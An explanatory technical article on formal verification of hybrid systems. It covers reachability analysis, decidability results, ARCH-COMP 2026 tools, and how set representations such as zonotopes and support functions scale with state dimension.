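# How hybrid-system reachability and proof scale with state dimension and nonlinearity

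## What is hybrid-system verification?

Hybrid-system verification is the part of formal methods that seeks to prove mathematically that a system with continuous motion and discrete switches never enters an unsafe state. The continuous part is usually physical, such as the temperature of a room or the position of a car. The switches often come from software, as when a controller cuts a motor, but physics can also cause them, as when two gear teeth collide and their velocity changes instantly. Verification aims to cover every starting state and disturbance that the model allows, usually infinitely many of each, whereas a test covers only a few.

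The standard model is the hybrid automaton, which has several modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for switching between them. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a machine whose state has a discrete part, which is a node in a graph, and a continuous part, which is a point in n-dimensional space.

### A thermostat with two modes

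Suppose that it is 0 °C outdoors and a thermostat controls the temperature x of a room. In the mode "off", the room cools according to the differential equation x′ = −0.1x, with time in hours. The equation gives the rate of change of x at each value of x, so the starting temperature determines all later temperatures while the heater stays off. In the mode "on", the equation is x′ = 0.1(40 − x), and the room warms towards 40 °C. The heater comes on when x falls to 18 and goes off when x rises to 22. These two conditions are called guards. Some guards only permit a switch, but these force one immediately.

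A switch can also change a continuous variable instantly, which is called a reset. The temperature cannot jump, but suppose the thermostat also has a timer c that runs at rate 1 and resets to 0 at every switch. The state is then the mode together with the values of x and c. The state dimension counts only the continuous variables, so it is two.

Let the heater be off at time 0, with the room somewhere between 20 and 21 °C and the timer at 0. A room that starts at x₀ has temperature x₀e^(−0.1t) after t hours. The coolest room reaches 18 °C after 10·ln(20/18) ≈ 1.05 hours and the warmest after 10·ln(21/18) ≈ 1.54 hours. At 1.3 hours, therefore, the possible states lie in both modes. Rooms that began above about 20.5 °C are still cooling, at temperatures between 18 and 18.44, while the others are already warming, at temperatures between 18 and 18.54. From the switch onwards the temperature is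 40 − 22e^(−0.1c). After two hours every room is in the mode "on", the timer reads between 0.46 and 0.95 hours, and the temperature is between 18.99 and 19.99 °C. (The switch has also reversed the order: the room that began warmest is now the coolest.)

That collection of states is the reachable set at two hours. In general, the reachable set contains every state the system can reach from any allowed starting state, under any allowed input and disturbance. The system is safe if this set contains no state that the user has declared unsafe.

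### Over-approximation and soundness

A formula gives the thermostat's reachable set exactly, but most systems have no such formula. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some states that cannot occur. A crude over-approximation for the thermostat uses only bounds on its cooling and warming rates. Between 18 and 21 °C, the room cools at 1.8 to 2.1 degrees an hour and warms at 1.9 to 2.2. These bounds imply that the switch happens between 0.95 and 1.67 hours and that the temperature at two hours is between 18.63 and 20.31 °C. The true temperature range lies inside this one.

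If the requirement is that the room be below 20.5 °C at two hours, the over-approximation meets it, so the true set does too, and the proof is complete. If the limit is 20.2 °C, the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, although no real trajectory reaches it. If the limit is 19.5 °C, the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region again, but now a real trajectory also reaches it, since a room that starts at 20 °C ends at 19.99 °C. The overlap alone does not distinguish these last two cases. Proving that the system is unsafe requires either a single trajectory that reaches an unsafe state or a set that overlaps the unsafe region and is known to lie wholly inside the reachable set. When only the over-approximation is known to overlap the unsafe region, the answer is "unknown", and the usual remedy is a tighter over-approximation, which takes more computation.

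A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is never wrong about the model that the user supplied. Because computers round numbers, a sound tool must also enclose its own rounding errors. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how two tools for nonlinear systems do this. Ariadne controls the rounding of every numerical operation, and DynIbex bounds both round-off and the truncation error of its integration formula. This guarantee covers only the model. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the companion report on linear dynamics, include a spacecraft rendezvous whose equations are a linear approximation of nonlinear ones, so a sound verdict there applies to the approximation. The same report lists separately the runs that treat time as a sequence of discrete instants, because these runs do not establish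 what happens between instants.

### Two routes to a proof

The first approach is to compute the reachable states forward in time. A tool divides the time horizon into short steps and, for each step, computes a set that contains every state the system can occupy during that step. The sequence of these over-approximations is called a flowpipe. If none of the sets intersects the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the end of the horizon, but the flowpipe alone does not show that it is safe afterward.

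The second route is to find an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no trajectory can leave. For the thermostat, the band from 18 to 22 °C is an invariant because the temperature only falls while the heater is off, the heater comes on at 18, the temperature then only rises, and the heater goes off at 22. This argument holds for all time and doesn't require computing trajectories, but it shows only that the temperature after two hours will be between 18 and 22. The theorem prover KeYmaera X uses this approach in differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. As Geretti and colleagues point out, it can handle unbounded time and unbounded sets of starting states. A barrier certificate applies the same idea through a function whose sign separates reachable from unsafe states and whose value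 cannot cross zero along any trajectory.

Computing reachable sets sometimes also yields an invariant, because a flowpipe that returns into itself is one. The task in one linear benchmark is to determine whether three vehicles that lose and regain radio contact keep their distance forever. According to Althoff and colleagues, the tool CORA computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and checked that the system re-entered the enlarged set.

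### What an algorithm can decide

Reachability is decidable for a class of hybrid automata if one algorithm can take any automaton in the class and any unsafe set, and always halt with the right answer about whether the automaton can reach that set. Only small classes of hybrid automata have this property.

The simplest class is timed automata, in which every continuous variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. A wider class is initialized rectangular automata. In a rectangular automaton, each variable has its own interval of permitted rates, and each guard and reset restricts each variable to an interval. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls at any rate between 2 and 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises at any rate between 1 and 3 cm per second with it in the other. A rectangular automaton is initialized if every switch that changes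 a variable's rate interval also resets that variable.

Reachability for initialized rectangular automata is decidable. The proof translates each automaton into a timed automaton, first replacing every variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values. Each of these changes at a constant rate within a mode, so rescaling turns every nonzero rate into 1. Variables with rate zero stay constant, so their values can be stored in the mode. The resulting timed automaton has 2n + 1 clocks for n original variables. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton's description, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

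Small extensions of this class can make reachability undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues show that this happens for automata in which all variables but one are clocks, if the remaining variable can switch between two rates without being reset. A single stopwatch, with rates 1 and 0, is enough. Reachability is also undecidable if the non-clock variable has one fixed rate other than 1 and guards may compare variables with each other.

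The proof builds an automaton that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. With rates 2 and 1, a clock value of 2^(1−u) represents a counter value of u, so adding one to the counter halves the clock value. The construction uses five clocks and one two-rate variable, so undecidability begins at a state dimension of six or lower and has little to do with the number of variables.

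A time limit makes reachability decidable for only some hybrid automata. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) study whether an automaton can reach a given mode within a fixed time T. Because time is dense, a run of bounded duration can still contain any number of switches. They prove that this problem is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, by showing that any mode reachable within T can be reached with a limited number of switches. The problem stays undecidable if a model allows both positive and negative rates.

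| Class of automaton | Reachability, any time | Reachability within a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Timed | Decidable | Decidable |
| Initialized rectangular | Decidable | Decidable |
| Rectangular, no negative rates | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Rectangular, rates of both signs | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Linear hybrid automata | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the last row, "linear hybrid automata" means automata with linear constraints on rates, guards and resets, whose rates do not depend on the state. The term does not refer to systems of the form x′ = Ax. Reachability for linear hybrid automata is at least semidecidable, meaning that a step-by-step search finds an unsafe state if one is reachable but may run forever if none is. Automata with a differential equation such as x′ = Ax + b in each mode include constant rates as a special case, so reachability is undecidable for them too.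 Other decidable classes include the o-minimal hybrid systems. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) extends these to models with probabilities and shows that reachability is decidable where the underlying logical theory is decidable, as it is for the ordered field of real numbers.

The thermostat belongs to none of the decidable classes in the table. Its rates depend on the temperature, and even the version with rate intervals has rates of both signs and keeps its temperature when it switches. A few lines of arithmetic were still enough to answer the question for it. Undecidability means that no single procedure answers correctly for every system in a class, but many individual systems in the class can still be easy.

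Tools exploit this mainly by answering "unknown" when they cannot decide, which a decision procedure may not do. The automata in the undecidability proof also depend on perfect precision. Telling a counter value of 50 from 51 requires distinguishing clock readings of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁵. A tool that computes its sets with slight imprecision would lose that distinction and return "unknown", but the safety of a brake or gearbox rarely depends on such a small difference. Many practical problems also involve little or no switching. Three of the eight linear benchmarks of 2026 are purely continuous, as are most of the seven nonlinear ones, and for these a flowpipe over a bounded time can be computed in finitely many steps.

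When a system can switch modes many times, a tool can instead limit how many switches it checks. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on piecewise constant dynamics (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool BACH lists the paths through the graph of modes up to a given depth, 30 switches by default, and checks each with a linear program. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) gets around the barrier more theoretically, by restricting differential dynamic logic to a fragment for robust systems, roughly those in which small perturbations do not fundamentally change the behaviour.

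### ARCH-COMP and its tools

The best current evidence on what verification tools can do comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which tools for continuous and hybrid systems run shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) lists seven categories: piecewise constant dynamics, linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics, systems with neural networks, theorem proving, stochastic models, and falsification (the search for a trajectory that violates the requirement). The online proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), list reports for all of these except stochastic models.

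Tool authors in three of the categories submit their code in a container, and the organisers' system runs it on one server. In 2026 the system ran two entries from the linear category, five from the nonlinear and four from the neural-network category, and all eleven passed. A rerun confirms that the code produces the published output on known hardware, but it does not check the mathematics behind a "safe" verdict. The reruns also did not cover every tool. KeYmaera X competed in the nonlinear category but is not among the entries that Holzinger and Ladner list. Bu and colleagues state in their disclaimer that an independent evaluation verified their results, but a few paragraphs later they say that no independent authority checked them and that the developers used their own machines. The second statement is more credible, because Holzinger and Ladner record no entries from their category.

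The linear and nonlinear reports do not rank the tools, and a traffic benchmark in the nonlinear category shows why a ranking would mislead. JuliaReach verified it in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573, but JuliaReach solved an easier problem. The benchmark lets disturbances vary over time, which JuliaReach does not support, so it treated them as unknown constants. Its proof therefore covers fewer behaviours than the other two proofs.

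Expert tuning also distorts benchmark results. Developers usually know the benchmarks in advance and choose step sizes and other settings for each one. Ordinary users have neither the time nor the knowledge to do this. The linear category therefore includes random systems that the server generates at evaluation time. CORA's automatic algorithms solved all six of these, with up to 5,000 variables, in under a minute each. JuliaReach, running a simple loop that halves the step size until it gets an answer, returned no results for systems with 500 or more variables, although with hand-picked settings it was much faster than CORA on several of the benchmarks known in advance. Althoff and colleagues consider the random systems the best available guide to performance in practice, and that seems right, at least for linear systems without switches.

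The tools differ mainly in how they store sets. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope, stored as a centre and a list of generator vectors. A support function gives how far a set extends in any direction. A Taylor model is a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error. The last column of the table covers only the linear, nonlinear and neural-network categories.

| Tool | Main method | Systems | Entries in 2026 |
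|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceEx | Support functions | Linear, hybrid | None |
| Flow* | Taylor models | Nonlinear, hybrid | None |
| CORA | Zonotopes and other sets | Linear, nonlinear, hybrid | All three |
| JuliaReach | Support functions, zonotopes, Taylor models | Linear, nonlinear, hybrid | All three |
| Ariadne | Rigorous numerics with controlled rounding | Nonlinear, hybrid | Nonlinear |
| DynIbex | Runge-Kutta integration with error bounds | Nonlinear, differential-algebraic | Nonlinear |
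| KeYmaera X | Proof in differential dynamic logic | Nonlinear, hybrid | Nonlinear |
| PRoTECT | Search for polynomial barrier certificates | Polynomial, without switching | Nonlinear |

SpaceEx still competed in the linear category in 2021 (*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, 2021), and both CORA and JuliaReach can read its file format. Flow* was already missing from the nonlinear category in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). Any capacity figure for either tool therefore comes from older runs, often on different hardware, and is not directly comparable with 2026 timings.

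## Why do sets of states grow costly with dimension?

A tool that builds a flowpipe repeats the same few operations on sets at every time step. For a system x′ = Ax with disturbances, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, a survey of the field, give a step that amounts to

Sₖ = e^(Aτ)Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ D

Here Sₖ is the set for step k, τ is the length of a step, and D is a small set that covers the disturbances and the error from cutting time into steps. Multiplying by the matrix e^(Aτ) is a linear map that moves every state in the set forward in time by τ. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other, so it pairs every state with every disturbance. For a hybrid system, we must also intersect the set with each guard to find the states that can switch.

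How much computation these three operations need at state dimension n depends on how the computer stores the set. Most representations make at least one of them inexact or hard to compute, and the rest have other drawbacks.

### Grids and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The most direct way to store a set is to divide the state space into cells and mark the ones the set touches. With 10 cells per axis, n dimensions need 10ⁿ cells. That is 100 cells for the thermostat with its timer, a million for a system with six variables, and 10¹² for a drone, whose position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate take three numbers each. Ten cells per axis is coarse, and a finer grid with 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per point needs 8 MB in three dimensions, 800 MB in four, 80 GB in five and 8 TB in six.

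Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually works on such a grid. It finds the states from which disturbances can force the system into an unsafe state however well the controller responds, which is a harder problem than computing a flowpipe. The method starts with a function l(x) that is negative at unsafe states and positive elsewhere, such as the signed distance to the unsafe set. The value V(x) is the lowest l along the trajectory from x when the control inputs keep that minimum as high as possible and the disturbances push it as low as possible. Where V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee safety. V satisfies a partial differential equation that relates its change over time to its slopes, and a solver works backwards from the end of the time horizon, updating V at each grid point from the values at neighbouring points.

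This approach handles strongly nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape. But the solver must update every point, including the many that don't affect the answer, so time and memory grow exponentially with n. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives the same limit. Better hardware explains little of the progress that has been made, because at 100 points per axis, a thousand times the memory adds only one and a half dimensions. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) concludes that the limit rules out grid-based tools for many key applications in robotics and control.

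Some methods get around this limit by avoiding the full grid. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) solves smaller problems for parts of a system and recombines the answers, which made a six-dimensional quadrotor model tractable. The solver DeepReach trains a neural network to represent V instead of storing a table of values. This removes the storage problem, but the network's accuracy must be established separately.

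### Boxes and the wrapping effect

A box takes little memory to store, since it needs only a lower and an upper bound for each of the n variables, or 2n numbers. But a linear map can rotate the box out of line with the axes, and a tool that stores only boxes then has to enclose the result in a larger box. The next step rotates the larger box, including the corners that no real trajectory reaches, and encloses it again. This repeated growth is called the wrapping effect.

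The system x′ = −y, y′ = x shows how large it can be. Every state circles the origin at a constant distance, completing a turn in 2π units of time, so the true reachable set rotates without changing size. Take a square that extends a distance w from its centre along each axis, and rotate it by a small angle h (in radians). The corner that is now furthest to the right lies w cos h + w sin h from the centre. The new box is therefore wider by a factor of cos h + sin h, and the same holds for its height. A full turn takes 2π/h steps, so it multiplies the width by

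(cos h + sin h)^(2π/h)

For small h, cos h is close to 1 and sin h is close to h, so this is close to (1 + h)^(2π/h), which tends to e^(2π) ≈ 535 as h shrinks. Steps of 45 degrees multiply the width by 16 per turn, steps of 10 degrees by 199 and steps of 1 degree by 480. Smaller steps make this error worse, although they usually reduce error in numerical integration. After two turns in very small steps, the box is more than 280,000 times too wide.

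The same calculation works for any matrix. If one step applies a matrix A, the widths of the box change from w to |A|w, where |A| is A with every minus sign removed. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a stable filter from signal processing. The largest eigenvalue of A has magnitude 0.95, so errors in the real system die out, but the largest eigenvalue of |A| is 2.21, so the box more than doubles at each step. The filter's output settles near 14, while the computed interval for it is 117 wide after 10 steps and about 10³³ wide after 100.

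Boxing a rotated set can overestimate it more in higher dimensions. Revol notes that for a rotation A in n dimensions, no row of |A| sums to more than √n. Boxing a rotated cube can therefore widen each side by a factor of up to √n. In 100 dimensions, each side can grow tenfold and the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in one step.

One remedy is to box the set less often. If the tool above encloses the rotating square only after each quarter turn, the square lines up with the axes again and the box fits it exactly. Another is to let the axes of the box turn with the set. Lohner's method recomputes suitable axes at every step, which takes computation proportional to n³. Revol also tests axes chosen once and kept, which need computation proportional to only n² per step afterwards but have a weaker theoretical bound on the error.

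### Polytopes and ellipsoids

A general polytope can follow a rotation exactly. A computer can store it as a list of either linear inequalities or vertices, and the two lists can differ greatly in length. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions needs 40 inequalities but has 1,048,576 vertices.

Intersecting polytopes stored as inequalities only requires joining two lists, but their Minkowski sum is hard to compute because it can have exponentially many faces. With vertices, intersection is hard, and the Minkowski sum requires adding every vertex of one polytope to every vertex of the other. Switching between the two forms helps little. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that the conversion is NP-hard and makes polytope methods extremely slow above about five dimensions. Even finding the bounding box of a polytope stored as inequalities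 requires solving 2n linear programs, one for each side of the box, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) describes.

Ellipsoids avoid this growth because each is stored as a centre and a symmetric matrix, which always take n(n + 3)/2 numbers in n dimensions, or 5,150 in 100 dimensions. A linear map also turns one ellipsoid into another exactly. But the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Efficient algorithms can enclose the sum in a new ellipsoid, according to *Ellipsotopes* (2021). A system with disturbances needs such an enclosure at every step, however, and the errors accumulate.

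### Zonotopes

Zonotopes make both the linear map and the Minkowski sum exact without listing faces or vertices. With centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, each a vector of n numbers, a zonotope is the set

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1 }

Each generator defines a line segment through the origin, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments, shifted to c. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) gives a hexagon.

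Applying a matrix M to any point of Z gives Mc + β₁Mg₁ + … + βₚMgₚ. The image is therefore the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ, and no enclosure is needed. The rotating square keeps its two generators, which rotate with it, so its size stays the same after any number of turns, apart from rounding error. To compute the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, the tool adds their centres and puts their generators into one list.

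That list is the drawback. If the set D in each step is a box, it contributes n new generators every time. The order of a zonotope is the number of its generators divided by n, so a box has order 1, and a zonotope that starts as a box reaches order 1,001 after 1,000 steps. In 100 dimensions, the last set then consists of about 10 million numbers, and the whole flowpipe takes about 40 GB. As Althoff and colleagues put it in their survey, time and memory grow quadratically with the number of steps. (For linear systems with constant coefficients, a rearrangement of the calculation avoids this growth without adding error, but it does not carry over to nonlinear ones.)

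### What order reduction loses

Tools usually control this growth by order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) divides the common methods into boxing and absorption. Boxing keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box, which needs only n generators, one per axis. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the enclosed generators' entries along that axis. Absorption picks n generators that span the space, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens them enough to cover it.

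Either method can be far better than the other, depending on the set. The generators (4, 4), (1, −1) and (1, 1) describe a long diagonal rectangle of area 40. Because (1, 1) is parallel to (4, 4), absorbing it gives (5, 5) and (1, −1), which describe exactly the same set. Boxing all three gives a square of area 144. The generators (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) describe a set of area 8.4, and boxing them gives 8.8. Absorbing (0, 1) into the other two, which are almost parallel, stretches both elevenfold and gives 48.4.

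Boxing also discards information about which variables rise and fall together. In the first example, x and y are nearly equal throughout the rectangle, but the square contains points where one is 6 and the other −6. A proof that two vehicles keep their distance, or that two voltages stay close, may need this information.

Repeated reduction also brings back the wrapping effect. Without reduction, a tool can make the over-approximation of a linear system as tight as desired by taking smaller steps. With reduction at each step, Althoff and colleagues point out, this is generally no longer true, for the same reason as with the rotating square. The user has to choose an order, and a higher order gives a tighter over-approximation but takes longer to compute.

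The importance of the reduction method is less clear. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares seven methods on zonotopes from a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall, and finds that all of them increase the volume by similar amounts and that the shape of the set matters more than the method. Krsmanović and colleagues find large differences between methods on eleven nonlinear scenarios, and in some runs with an established method the set grew until the analysis failed. The two results are compatible because the pendulum study reduced the same zonotope once with each method, whereas the nonlinear runs fed every reduced set into the next step, where small differences can compound.

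RAZeR, Krsmanović and colleagues' method, takes the next step into account. For each surplus generator g and the coming linear map M, it subtracts the sum of the entries of |Mg| from the sum of the entries of |M||g|. The difference is the width added by boxing g before the map instead of after it. For g = (1, 1) and a rotation by 45 degrees, the two sums are 1.41 and 2.83, so boxing first doubles the total width. RAZeR makes a similar estimate for absorption and picks the option with the smaller estimate for each generator. In almost all the scenarios, it gave tighter final sets than even the best of four standard methods, and it took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on the ROBE and JET benchmarks, apparently because it predicted the next map poorly there.

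### Support functions

The support function ρ(ℓ) of a set is the largest value of ℓ·x over all states x in the set, and it measures how far the set extends in direction ℓ. The set lies in the half-space ℓ·x ≤ ρ(ℓ), so evaluating ρ in several directions gives an enclosing polytope. Linear maps and Minkowski sums can also be computed exactly. A tool finds how far the image of a set under a matrix M extends in direction ℓ by evaluating the original support function in direction Mᵀℓ, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two sets' support functions.

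The number of directions needed to enclose a set of states closely grows exponentially with the state dimension n, whereas a bounding box needs only 2n. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) cites an optimal bound on the order of 1/ε^(n−1) directions for an enclosure within a relative distance ε of the set. For an accuracy of 10%, that is about 100 directions in three dimensions and a billion in ten.

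This exponential growth matters only if the user wants the whole shape. To check that a room stays below 20.5 °C, a tool has to compute the support function in only one direction, however many other variables the building model has. High-dimensional verification of linear systems relies heavily on propagating a few directions through the dynamics instead of a complete set.

The table compares storage and computation for a square matrix M, omitting constant factors in the last three columns. It follows the survey by Althoff and colleagues, who assume that each polytope or zonotope has n generators, except for the grid row and the storage counts for the constrained zonotope (explained below) and support function. A grid has k cells per axis, and a constrained zonotope has q equations.

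| Representation | Numbers stored | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | kⁿ | kⁿ or more, inexact | kⁿ or more | kⁿ |
| Box | 2n | Result not a box | n | n |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | n³ | Result not an ellipsoid | Result not an ellipsoid |
| Polytope, inequalities | 2n(n + 1) | n³ if M is invertible | 2ⁿ | Constant |
| Polytope, vertices | n2ⁿ | n²2ⁿ | n4ⁿ | More than polynomial |
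| Zonotope | n(n + 1) | n³ | n | Result not a zonotope |
| Support function, n directions | n(n + 1) | n³ | n | No closed formula |
| Constrained zonotope | (n + q)(n + 1) | n³ | n | n |

Much of the progress in the field comes from replacing computation that grows as 2ⁿ in the state dimension n with computation that grows as n³. According to *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (Althoff, 2017), early reachability tools had exponential complexity, whereas SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA are polynomial in the dimension. Doubling the dimension multiplies the work of mapping a zonotope of fixed order by eight, while adding just one dimension to a grid with 10 cells per axis multiplies the work by ten.

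Polynomial growth still limits the dimensions that tools can handle. At order 10, one linear map takes about 10⁷ multiplications in 100 dimensions and 10¹³ in 10,000, and a flowpipe may need thousands of these maps. In 2018, Bogomolov and colleagues put the practical limit for set operations at a few hundred dimensions, when ordinary matrix software could already handle tens of thousands. Every row of the table except the grid describes convex sets, which suit linear dynamics. Nonlinear dynamics make sets nonconvex, and tools then use representations that need more computation, such as polynomial zonotopes.

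### Why guards are awkward

Zonotopes and support functions handle continuous linear motion well. But often only part of the current set satisfies a guard, and the tool has to compute an intersection to separate that part from the rest.

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but the piece that a guard cuts off usually isn't. If the set is the square with x and y between −1 and 1, and the guard is x + y ≥ 1, the states that can switch form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any zonotope that contains this triangle has at least twice its area, so at least half of the enclosure consists of states that can't switch. The loss can be much worse in higher dimensions. The corner cut off an n-dimensional cube in the same way has a bounding box n! times its volume, a factor of 6 in three dimensions and 3.6 million in ten. A zonotope with more generators can be tighter than the box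 but can't be exact. Althoff and colleagues note that smaller time steps don't remove this error either. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces it but gives the tool more sets to follow.

Intersections are hard to compute with support functions because the extent of an intersection in one direction depends on the two sets' extents in other directions. If the guard is moved to x + y ≥ 2, for example, it touches the square only at (1, 1). The square alone gives x ≥ −1, and the guard alone puts no lower limit on x. Combining these two bounds gives only x ≥ −1, although the true lower limit is 1. To find the true limit in a direction ℓ, a tool must write ℓ as the sum of two vectors, evaluate one set's support function at each, and search for the split with the smallest total. This is an optimisation problem in n variables for every direction of interest, so tools often compute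 an over-approximation instead.

Support functions can check whether a set intersects a guard that is a single half-space, although *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* says they cannot check whether an intersection is empty. This check takes one evaluation. For example, the square extends only to x + y = 2, so it cannot reach a guard at x + y ≥ 3. For guards with several conditions, the tool has to search for a direction that separates the two sets.

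Constrained zonotopes make intersection exact by adding linear equations that the coefficients β₁, …, βₚ must satisfy. They can represent any polytope, including the triangle above, and all three operations are exact and take little computation. Analyzing the resulting set takes more. The highest temperature in an ordinary zonotope is a simple sum over its generators, but finding it in a constrained zonotope requires solving a linear program. Each intersection also adds equations and generators, so the tool eventually has to reduce these sets too. Zonotope bundles instead store a list of zonotopes and represent their intersection without computing it. Intersecting with another zonotope then only means adding it to the list, but the Minkowski sum is no longer exact.

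## How are very large linear systems verified?

A linear system without switching has no guards, so a tool needs only two of the three set operations, the linear map and the Minkowski sum. It can compute both exactly with zonotopes or support functions. *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, by Althoff and Frehse, describes these as the two most scalable set representations. Beyond a few hundred variables, the main obstacle is often computing the matrix exponential rather than operating on the sets. The methods that handle the largest systems avoid computing the full matrix.

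### From one step to the next

A linear system with inputs has the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is a vector of control inputs and disturbances and the matrix B determines how they act on the state. Without inputs, a system that starts at x₀ is at e^(At)x₀ after time t. The matrix exponential e^(At) is the infinite sum I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 + …, and for a single variable it is the ordinary exponential, as in the thermostat's x₀e^(−0.1t). With inputs, the state after a further step of length τ is

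x(t + τ) = e^(Aτ)x(t) + ∫₀^τ e^(A(τ−s))Bu(t + s) ds

The first term depends only on the current state, and the integral depends only on the inputs during the step. Any current state can occur together with any allowed input, so the next set contains every sum of a possible first term and a possible integral. Writing Φ for e^(Aτ), and D for a set that contains every possible value of the integral, gives the step from the previous section:

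Sₖ₊₁ = ΦSₖ ⊕ D

For a short step, the integral is close to τBu. Tools therefore compute τBu for all allowed u and add a margin, roughly proportional to τ², to account for how the inputs' effect changes during the step.

The recurrence also needs a first set S₀ that covers the whole interval from 0 to τ. Althoff takes the convex hull of the set of initial states and its image under Φ, which covers straight paths between them, and enlarges it to cover the inputs and the curvature of the real paths. The next set covers the interval from τ to 2τ, and so on. A discrete-time tool starts from the initial states themselves, so its sets cover only the instants 0, τ, 2τ and so on. It also holds the inputs constant within each step.

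### Propagating directions instead of sets

Applying the recurrence repeatedly gives

Sₖ = ΦᵏS₀ ⊕ Φᵏ⁻¹D ⊕ … ⊕ ΦD ⊕ D

This formula contains only linear maps and Minkowski sums of two known sets, S₀ and D. Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, use support functions to evaluate it. Let ρ(ℓ, S) be the extent of a set S in direction ℓ. A matrix applied to the set becomes its transpose applied to the direction, and the extents of the terms add up. If ℓ₀ = ℓ and each later direction is ℓⱼ₊₁ = Φᵀℓⱼ, then

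ρ(ℓ, Sₖ) = ρ(ℓₖ, S₀) + ρ(ℓ₀, D) + ρ(ℓ₁, D) + … + ρ(ℓₖ₋₁, D)

The tool keeps a running total of the sum over D. At each step it multiplies one vector by Φᵀ, adds one term to the total and evaluates the support function of S₀ once. The multiplication takes n² operations, whereas mapping a zonotope with n generators takes n³. For 1,000 variables, that is a million operations compared with a billion.

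The tool never encloses Sₖ in a simpler shape, so it avoids the wrapping effect. For the rotating square from the previous section, with half-width w, it finds the extent in the direction (1, 0) by turning the direction at each step and leaving the square where it started. After an eighth of a turn the formula gives 1.41w, the true extent of the tilted square. After a full turn it gives w again, whereas boxing the square at each step would give a larger value.

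The drawback is that each run gives a bound in only one direction, and each further direction needs its own sequence of vectors. Le Guernic and Girard say the overall complexity of their approach is comparable to that of the best zonotope and ellipsoid methods.

### Splitting the sets into blocks

Bogomolov and colleagues keep the matrices at full size but work with sets in two dimensions. They divide the n variables into n/2 pairs, enclose the starting values of each pair in a polygon, and divide the powers of Φ into matching 2 × 2 blocks. To find the reachable values of the first pair after k steps, they apply each block in the top row of Φᵏ to the corresponding starting polygon, then take the Minkowski sum of the results and the accumulated inputs. In two dimensions, a polygon needs few directions to enclose a set closely. They can also skip computing the reachable values of any pair that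 the property does not mention.

When the input set is the same at every step, the method computes each result directly from the starting polygons, so errors do not pass from one step to the next. The remaining error arises because the method, like boxing, loses the relations between variables in different pairs. Bogomolov and colleagues prove a bound on the one-step error that is small when variables in different pairs influence each other weakly.

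The largest model used to test the block method was an electrical circuit with 10,913 variables. The method proved limits on two of these variables in 392 seconds, including at times between steps. On a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station, it bounded all variables in 160 seconds, while SpaceEx took 8,120 seconds. SpaceEx crashed or stopped on every model with more than 384 variables. The block method did worse on properties that combine many variables, because the errors from many pairs of variables add up. It failed to prove the space station model's safety property, which involves half the model's variables, and the safety property of a 1,006-variable model, which involves all of them.

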